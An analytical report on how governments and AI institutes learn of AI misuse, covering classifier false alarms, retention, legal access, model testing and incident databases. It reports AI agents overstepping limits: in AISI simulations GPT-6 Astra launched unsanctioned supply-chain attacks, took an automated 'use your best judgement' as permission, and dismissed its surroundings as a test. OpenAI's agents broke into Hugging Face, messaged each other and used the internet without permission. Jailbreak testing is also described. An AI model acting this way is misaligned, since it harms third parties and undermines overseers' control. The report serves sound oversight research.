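A few authorised employees can read flagged conversations, and the company may then warn the user or suspend or close the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the number appealed. The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the number of criminals, because it includes accounts used from unsupported countries, and one person can open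 thousands of accounts.

Referral to the police is a separate decision, and the company largely sets its own threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of an 18-year-old in British Columbia. In a letter to Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister responsible for AI, OpenAI said that human reviewers had examined the account and the company had banned it. But the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's test for telling the police.

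Eight months later, the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Canadian police (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)). Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack (Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026)). OpenAI then promised to report threats even if the user names no target or time (Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*). It also said it would refer the same account under its new rules, The Logic reported.

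The Canadian government could not have asked for this account in 2025, because it had no reason to know the account existed. A timely referral might have helped the police, but it would not necessarily have informed the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies models rather than individual suspects.

Other developers publish less about how they look for misuse. Sidhu and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of eleven companies. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI explicitly commit to monitoring both users and outputs. Google DeepMind commits to monitoring users but is vague about outputs, and Meta is vague about outputs and does not mention monitoring users. The comparison covers only the frameworks, which can be misleading about what companies do. For example, Anthropic's framework does not mention monitoring users either, although the company bans millions of them.

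### What "all flagged cases" would contain

Asking a developer for all its flagged cases would be a poor way for an institute to study misuse, because most of them could be false alarms. Suppose a service handles 1 billion conversations a day, of which one in a million is harmful. If its classifier detects 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will flag about 1 million conversations a day, of which only 900 are harmful.

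| Invented daily figures | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999,999 | 1,000,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 1,100 is genuine. The genuine share is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of conversations that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. When *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber genuine alerts even if *f* is low. For half the alerts to be genuine, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 1.1 million.

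If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alert, more than 4,000 people would need a full working day to read one day's alerts. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in August. The institute would also receive about a million innocent conversations, some of them very private, and would still miss 100 harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 alerts would contain about one true case, so it wouldn't help much to find misuse, but it would let the institute estimate how often the classifier is wrong.

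The developer can use a second check to raise the share of alerts that are true cases. If this check keeps 90 per cent of the true cases and 1 per cent of the false alarms, 810 true cases remain among about 10,800 alerts, or roughly one in 13. These figures hold only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag a nurse's question about overdoses as a threat, the second adds little.

In practice, false alarms follow patterns. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also had misses, flagging only 31 per cent of conversations in a group that involved unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These results are from 2024, and the classifiers have probably changed since.

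The number of alerts also depends on how sensitive the developer makes its classifier, so a company could halve its count by raising the threshold, even if misuse stayed the same. An institute would learn more from the cases that staff had confirmed, along with the number of conversations screened and the estimated error rates. Those cases would have included the Tumbler Ridge account, because OpenAI had confirmed that the account broke its rules, although the company did not refer it to the police.

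### Patterns without individual conversations

A developer can also report what large numbers of people do without showing anyone their conversations. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, was an early system for this. It works as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of, for instance, the task, leaving out private information.
2. Software groups similar descriptions.
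3. Another model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information.

Analysts then see the remaining groups and their sizes. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94 per cent to the right category. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost gives a developer little reason to refuse an institute's request for totals.

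The privacy steps limit what Clio can find. It leaves out small groups of conversations, so one person's request for help with a weapon would not appear. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. The 2024 version also did not support analysis by geography, so a British institute could not have used it to learn what people in Britain were doing.

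When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it turns off the usual minimum group size and final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Whether an institute receives aggregate totals or information that identifies suspects therefore depends on which version of the results Anthropic shares.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, three outside groups used it to run their own studies (Anthropic, 2026): a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May, but saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and details that would help people break its rules, but had no other say over the findings. It altered or removed less than 5 per cent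 of the categories in each study.

The pilot shows that outsiders can ask their own questions about a developer's usage data. The groups studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves, but not misuse. According to Anthropic's appendix, the data covered only free users and individual subscribers, not Team, Enterprise or API customers. An institute could not use this data to learn how banks or hospitals use Claude.

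Researchers also disagree about how private such summaries are. An outside audit for Anthropic failed to identify any users. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical histories from up to 65 per cent of the artificial conversations they targeted in a local copy of Clio, and they doubt that the audit ruled out their kind of attack. Governments that receive summaries should therefore not treat them as completely anonymous.

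### How long the records last

Even a government with a right to see the records has to request them before the company deletes them. The table lists some of the retention periods that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

| Developer | Record | How long the developer keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Consumer chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Anthropic | Chat flagged as breaking the usage policy | Text up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
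| Anthropic | Business use of its strongest models | 30 days, with exceptions |
| OpenAI | API logs for detecting abuse | Usually up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | API use under a zero-retention contract | No prompts or answers, except suspected child abuse images |

The long retention periods in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* apply to conversations that its classifiers have flagged, and Anthropic applies the same periods to flagged chats in its business products. It therefore keeps records of suspected misuse longer than evidence of harm that nobody suspected, which it soon deletes.

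In the boiler example, the engineer asked his question on 3 March and the developer heard of the death on 12 April. Under the standard API settings OpenAI describes, the developer could have deleted the log by 2 April. The developer may keep a log longer if the law requires it or if keeping it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm, but in March nobody knew of any harm.

Zero-retention contracts leave even less of a record. Banks, hospitals and law firms use them because they have duties of confidentiality. OpenAI requires prior approval for such a contract, which makes it harder for an anonymous criminal to get one. An employee, or an intruder with stolen login details, could still misuse an approved company's account.

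Anthropic restricted these contracts on 9 June 2026. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, business customers had to accept 30 days of retention to use its strongest models. The company argued that it could detect some misuse, including state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, only by analysing many requests together. The rule also applied to customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Records from Amazon's Bedrock and Google's platform stayed in those companies' clouds, so a government might have to ask Amazon or Google for them.

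After many customers objected, Anthropic announced an alternative. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitors search the records for serious misuse and send alerts directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

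OpenAI previewed a similar system on 19 August. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer can choose to show OpenAI the conversations, for example to appeal.

These systems may detect misuse better than the old zero-retention contracts, under which monitors could examine each exchange only on its own. They also move the evidence to the customer. Suppose an intruder uses a bank's account to prepare an attack on a power company. An institute that asked OpenAI about it might get a category, a severity rating and a date. The institute would have to ask the bank for the conversations, but the bank has no agreement with it and may prefer to deal with the intrusion quietly.

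OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular customers when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. But it must notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a customer that is itself the suspect will know to stop.

None of these arrangements applies to an open-weight model on a private machine, since its developer has no logs to keep or delete.

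### What the law lets a government obtain

Under OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026, American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain a user's conversations. For other information, such as a name or email address, they need a subpoena, a court order or a similar legal demand. A request must identify the account and the time period it covers. An investigator with a suspect can meet these conditions, but an institute trying to discover misuse cannot name the accounts in advance.

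CAISI cannot issue subpoenas. It could ask the police or the FBI what they had found, but they get warrants for criminal investigations, not for general research on models.

OpenAI sometimes accepts a legal order directly from a foreign government, but otherwise that government must request records through a treaty or another agreement between governments. British investigators can send orders to American companies under an agreement with the United States, but it covers serious crime, not AISI's research. Records of users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland belong to OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order authorised by an Irish judge or a request through official channels between governments.

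The EU AI Act allows the Commission to demand information, and a company policy cannot override the Act. But the Commission and a developer could disagree about whether a demand meant to check the developer's compliance covers its customers' conversations.

OpenAI will preserve an account's data for 90 days if the authorities ask it to while they obtain a warrant, and for another 90 if they ask again. It may disclose data without a warrant if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. In other cases, it normally tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this.

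Governments make few such requests. The table combines figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports for late 2025 and from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* for early 2026.

| Type of request | Anthropic, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2 | 75 | 146 |
| Other account data | 20 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency | 0 | 10 | 28 |

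In late 2025, OpenAI supplied data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic supplied data for both requests for conversations it received. Intelligence agencies may obtain more. Anthropic reports national security demands separately, after a year's delay and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

Reports of child sexual abuse are far more numerous. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received for user data. Anthropic sent 15,079.

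Much of this reporting works because the companies know what to look for. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's reports came from software that compares uploaded files with a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. No such list could exist for fraud or espionage, where the same request may be innocent or criminal depending on who makes it. A general duty to report misuse would therefore produce many more doubtful cases.

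Privacy law also restricts what companies can share voluntarily. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars the communications providers it covers from giving users' messages to the government without legal process, except in cases such as emergencies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to share personal data only on certain legal grounds. A legal duty is one of them, so a binding demand gives a developer a clearer basis for sharing than a voluntary agreement does.

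Trade secrecy is a weaker barrier, because a company can choose to share its own secrets. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages developers from releasing usage data, even when doing so would serve the public interest, because the data could reveal who their customers are. A confidentiality agreement with an institute can reduce that risk, unless freedom of information law forces the institute to release the data.

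### Two cases that reached governments

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities, which it did not name. It told the public on 13 November.

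Some officials therefore knew about the campaign weeks before the public did. No American AI law required Anthropic to tell them. California's SB 53 was not yet in force, and it probably would not have covered the campaign anyway, because the campaign caused no known deaths or injuries and there was no sign of damage above $1 billion.

The second case concerns distillation. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Developers had made similar accusations in February. OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' committee on China, and Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also said it was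 sharing technical details with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

The agencies have their own intelligence sources, so it is unclear how much of their advisory came from the developers' records. Those records were probably valuable, because a developer can count the accounts and exchanges on its own service. But distillation by a competitor threatens a developer's business, so Anthropic and OpenAI had a strong reason to ask the government for help. They had much less to gain from sharing records of an ordinary fraud that their classifiers had missed for months.

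## What can an institute find out without the developer's records?

An institute that can't read a developer's logs can still test the model through an ordinary customer account and repeat the tests when the model changes. It can also download open-weight models, read incident reports and look for traces of AI in published text. From these methods it can learn a good deal about what a model can do, something about the harm it has done, and much less about who is using it and for what.

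### Testing the version that customers get

In a black-box test, the tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. A tester who uses the public interface faces the same safeguards as any other user. If an institute asks for help with a nerve agent through an ordinary account and gets a useful answer, other customers could probably get it too. Institutes can run these tests without the developer's cooperation, as AISI could with xAI's Grok.

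*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the American institute, then called CAISI, tested several public models in July 2026 to compare them with a Chinese one. CAISI's staff reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services and left the developers' filters on for the tests of safeguards. In one test they sent 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. They then repeated the requests with a jailbreak, which is wording that gets around a model's refusals. For each model they used the most effective of 30 jailbreaks that anyone could find online.

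Such a test can show that a safeguard fails, but not whether any customer has found the same weakness. The tester may also not know whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, which matters if the developer later changes the filter. Developers close accounts used to ask for this sort of help, so an institute without an agreement might lose its account halfway through the test.

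### AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

With a developer's help, an institute can also study a model's behaviour behind its safeguards. AISI did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before public release, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It published the results on 28 September, after OpenAI had launched the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers within days.

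The test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. AI agents had recently attacked real software projects in this way while taking hacking tests. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, set out to measure how often a model would do it unprompted:

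1. They had a model write 100 scenarios. In each, the agent had to break into a particular machine, and its instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack.
2. The agent usually started from a summary of its earlier work, which recorded a long series of failures. It also appeared to have internet access that somebody had left on by accident.
3. Other language models played the machines, the internet and the human programmers, so the agent could not harm anyone.
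4. The team turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.
5. They set aside the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing and used the other 90 for their main results. They ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did so, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. In a typical attack, Astra picked a project, wrote the malicious code, invented an identity and asked the project's maintainer to accept its contribution. Many runs ended while the agent was still trying to open a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

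For the ten scenarios that the team had set aside, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed was out of scope, and complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra asked its operator for permission in 82 per cent of runs on these scenarios. It always received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. This finding is relevant to companies that run agents overnight with a similar automatic reply.

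AISI discovered all of this without any customer's records. It did need OpenAI's cooperation, because customers with ordinary accounts can't turn off the classifiers or read the model's full chain of thought. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have stopped much of what they saw, but did not measure how much. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore applies to the model without its safeguards, and the public product should attack less often.

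### Repeating a test after an update

An institute that gives successive versions of a model the same test can see what has changed, even if the developer has said only that the new version is better. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers three OpenAI models that attacked the same simulated company network, Zero Energy. AISI had not deliberately planted a way into the network, but both versions of Astra found one.

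GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But AISI had again switched the safeguards off, no security staff were defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

If an institute changes the time limit, the tools or the wording between two tests of a model, it can't attribute a different result to the model. Developers make mistakes with test settings too. On 22 September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. A developer may also update a hosted model between two of an institute's tests, and the institute then knows only that something changed in the interval.

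Old questions can also leak into the data that developers use to train new models, so CAISI keeps some tests private. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But in July, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and never published.

### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

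A few runs are enough to prove that a model can do something, but proving that it almost never does something takes far more work. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below about 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A tester therefore needs about 3/*p* tests in a row without a failure to exclude a failure rate of *p*. The exact number is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is 2,995,731 for a rate of one in a million. The table uses an invented price of one cent for a short question and Thesis9's $50 for a long hacking run.

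| Failure rate to exclude | Tests needed, with no failures | Cost of short questions | Cost of hacking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $15 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 | $150 million |

An institute could afford to ask three million short questions, but not to run three million attempts on a simulated network. A failure rate of one in a million would still matter, because at that rate a service with ten million requests a day would fail about ten times daily.

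Testing even the short questions takes more work than the table suggests. If one question produces a failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs 4.7 million tests to exclude the same rate. Nobody can read three million answers, so the institute must rely on software to spot the failures. If the software catches a share *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*), so with software that misses half the failures, the institute needs six million tests instead of three million. If the software also wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, people must check about 6,000 false alarms.

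The tests must also be independent, and repeated runs of one scenario are not. Suppose a model completed each of AISI's 90 scenarios five times without an attack. Treating these runs as 450 independent tests would give an upper bound of 0.7 per cent. But if the five runs of a scenario tend to have the same result, the institute has learned little more than it would from 90 tests, which give a bound of 3.3 per cent.

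### Why test prompts differ from real use

Three million clean tests would still say nothing certain about the public's requests, because the institute wrote the tests. A model's failure rate in real use is an average over all the situations in which people use it:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … 

Each *r* is the failure rate in one kind of situation, and each *w* is that situation's share of all use. An institute can measure the *r* values by testing, but the *w* values are in the developer's or its customers' logs.

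AISI's result is equally consistent with rates of attempted attack in real use that differ by a factor of 100. Its scenarios described an agent with a difficult hacking task, a record of failure and an open internet connection. If one real task in 100,000 is like this and the safeguards stop nothing, Astra would attempt an attack in about three tasks per million. If only one task in 10 million is like this, it would attempt an attack in about three tasks per 100 million.

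Testers also choose situations where they expect trouble, so they can miss the ones they haven't thought of. Souly and colleagues looked for one kind of bad behaviour and consider it very unlikely that they found every other kind. Customers write in dozens of languages, paste in long documents, return to conversations after a week and connect the model to software that no tester has seen, and criminals try again when the model refuses.

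Another difficulty is that a model may notice it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra often wrote in its chain of thought that parts of its surroundings looked simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead with an attack. It was right about some of the errors it pointed out, including a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, but wrong about others. In one run, it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

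If Astra attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the test would exaggerate the danger. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the attacks, and perhaps some of the increase since GPT-5.6 Sol. They remain worried because Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and because it broke its instructions in either case. The second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on interpreting what the model wrote.

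### What an open-weight model reveals

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it without the developer's knowledge. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. Its staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers. To check that they had set it up correctly, they first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It rated the model as equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking ability. The four-month gap in hacking ability fits AISI's estimate that recent open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

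Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, were more impressed and found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The results may differ because the tasks did. The companies tested investigation and the discovery of flaws, whereas one of CAISI's main tests, ExploitBench, starts with a known flaw in Chrome's code and measures how much of a working attack the model can build. On that test, GLM-5.2 reached 21 per cent of the possible goals, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57 per cent. A defender who wants to know whether criminals can find flaws in her software might learn more from the companies' tests.

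In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved building an attack and gave no reason for it. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did.

These figures understate how easily somebody could misuse GLM-5.2, because a user with the weights can remove the refusals altogether. CAISI did not test a copy altered this way or the version on Z.ai's own servers, which may have extra filters.

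A big advantage of an open-weight model for testers is that the file stays the same. CAISI can return to its copy of GLM-5.2 in two years with better tests, and the developer can't update that copy in the meantime. But CAISI can't recall the copies other people have made. An institute that assesses a model three weeks after release can warn hospitals and banks what to expect, but it is too late to keep the model from anyone.

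### Who is using an open-weight model?

Nobody has a full record of how people use GLM-5.2. Z.ai and the cloud companies that offer the model can log only their own customers' requests. A person who runs it on a private machine can alter it, rename it and give it to someone else, who will not be counted as a user.

Hugging Face publishes download counts for each model on its site, but they are a poor guide to the number of users. CAISI ran a long series of tests on its copy of GLM-5.2, while someone else who downloaded the model may never have run it. One company might download a model once and use it to serve a million customers. Another might have software that downloads a new copy every night, adding 365 downloads a year for one product.

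Download counts are useful for comparing models. If one model gets fifty times as many downloads as another in its first week, an institute with time to test only one of them can choose the one with more downloads. The institute can also look for altered copies. When somebody publishes a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, the institute can download it, test it and track how quickly it spreads.

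Hosting data gives some information about how models are actually used. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many hosts, lists which companies offer a model and in what form. CAISI used such a listing to work out that Z.ai appeared to serve a compressed version of GLM-5.2, then tested that version. Traffic figures from hosts can show whether use is growing and which models customers are leaving. These figures cover only the hosts that publish them, and they don't distinguish a request to repair a program from a request to attack one.

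A case of misuse may therefore be discovered only by the victim or the police. Investigators might find an open-weight model on a suspect's computer, or a hospital's security staff might recognise the style of an automated attack. In either case the evidence concerns one attacker, and the institute learns of it only if the police or the hospital tell it.

### How the public incident databases collect cases

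Institutes can also learn from harm that has become public. Two databases collect reports from around the world: the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project.

The OECD monitor is largely automatic. It takes its data from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the groups into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have led to harm) and unrelated news. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

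Some of these incidents are the same event counted more than once. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a death reported in the news may be counted again when the family sues the following month. It also picks up articles about general trends rather than particular events.

Volunteers send news articles, court filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide how to handle them. Each incident entry is the editors' own account of one event, and the reports are evidence for it, so the editors normally add a later article about the same event to the existing entry as another report. They also record who built and who deployed the system, which helps an institute trace a failure to a model.

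The database held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) described it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, and 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues counted them. Its growth depends heavily on a few enthusiasts. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, most of whom send in what they happen to read.

Both databases accept events that caused no harm, which the OECD monitor labels hazards and the AI Incident Database labels near harm. They can therefore contain near misses that the European definition of a serious incident leaves out, but only if someone told a journalist about them.

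### What the press leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, only one in 64 would appear in the database. The boiler death would fail at the second filter, because nobody investigating the flue would think of AI.

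The cases that get reported are not typical. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American teenager is new, easy to describe and plainly about AI. A credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English, may harm thousands, but no applicant knows about it and no reporter writes about it. The same is true when CV software ranks a job applicant last.

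Press attention also shifts between subjects. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper from February 2026, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of coverage is growing while others' is shrinking. Since these are shares, a theme such as privacy could appear to decline only because editors had become more interested in deepfakes.

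Raw counts can be very misleading. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when a user sought support. Their first search of the OECD monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

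They then estimated the true numbers from surveys, web traffic and company statements:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, total harm grew by two-thirds while each conversation became considerably safer. An institute that saw only the press reports would have missed both the scale of the problem and the improvement. The estimates are rough, and after allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use was rising while the risk per conversation fell at 59 per cent.

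This method still depends on the developer, because Mengesha and colleagues could not have made their estimate without figures that OpenAI published. OpenAI reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning. It also reported how often each of its models responded well. The researchers applied these figures to every other company's chatbot because they had no better data.

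Deliberate misuse is even harder to track. When they tried the same approach on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether the risk was rising or falling, because attackers don't disclose their attacks and victims rarely report the ones that fail. They argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out when two years are compared, but the OECD's findings on press attention suggest that this bias is not constant.

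The databases are most useful as a source of leads. If three lawsuits describe the same failure in the same chatbot, an institute has good reason to test it, and the court papers may contain the conversations. Researchers also use the collected cases to check which real events a reporting law would cover.

### Traces of AI in public documents

People who use AI to write often publish the result, so outsiders can estimate AI use without anyone's logs. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) did this for governments in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*. They collected 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. They used documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, as a baseline.

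Pangram flagged almost none of the text in the 2021 documents as AI-written, which suggests that it produces few false positives on official prose. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The average flagged share was 7 per cent for the Chinese sources and 5 per cent for the American ones, too close to rank the two countries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates chatbots, had the highest share, at 13 per cent. The highest American share was 10 per cent, in the army journal *Military Review*. The White House science office showed no sign of AI, but that result rests on only five documents from 2026.

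The method is inexpensive, so an institute could repeat it every month on court filings, company reports or scientific papers. It can also cover American defence and intelligence agencies, which are exempt from publishing lists of their AI uses. But a writer can defeat a detector by rephrasing the text, and Pangram's accuracy in Chinese has had little independent checking.

Even a perfect detector would give an institute only a small part of the information it needs. It would show that somebody had used a language model to write a page, but Atkinson and O'Bryan cannot yet reliably tell which model, or whether it wrote a first draft or only corrected the grammar. A detector would also miss uses that leave no public text, such as ranking job applicants or breaking into a network.

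## How did governments learn of the AI-agent breaches of 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. Governments heard of these breaches from a victim, the companies or the news. No public body has said it detected any of them itself. OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission about a separate case, in which its agents took over a German website.

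### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use with more safeguards than in the test. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on these models broke into parts of Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company said that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, though it did not know whose, and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler identifies the agency as the FBI. American investigators therefore heard of the attack from the victim before OpenAI knew its own agents had carried it out.

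OpenAI had seen several warning signs by then. A later technical report by OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff traced suspicious traffic to a hacking test, but advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that somebody had taken control of an internal software service, and later traced this to agents |
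| 19 July | An alert led staff to more unexpected activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and concluded that its agents were probably behind the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI believed its repairs had solved the problems from early July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

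It is hard to say when OpenAI "knew", because one team saw the agents' messages in May but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp their significance even in early July. Under a law that covers only completed break-ins, the reporting period would have begun on 20 July. A duty to report near misses could have alerted a government around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but only if the team had recognised what the messages meant.

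OpenAI and Anthropic both privately informed the European Commission of their incidents before these became public, a senior Commission official said on 31 July (Foo, 2026, for Reuters). OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and published the news the next day, so the Commission probably had little more than a day's notice of OpenAI's announcement.

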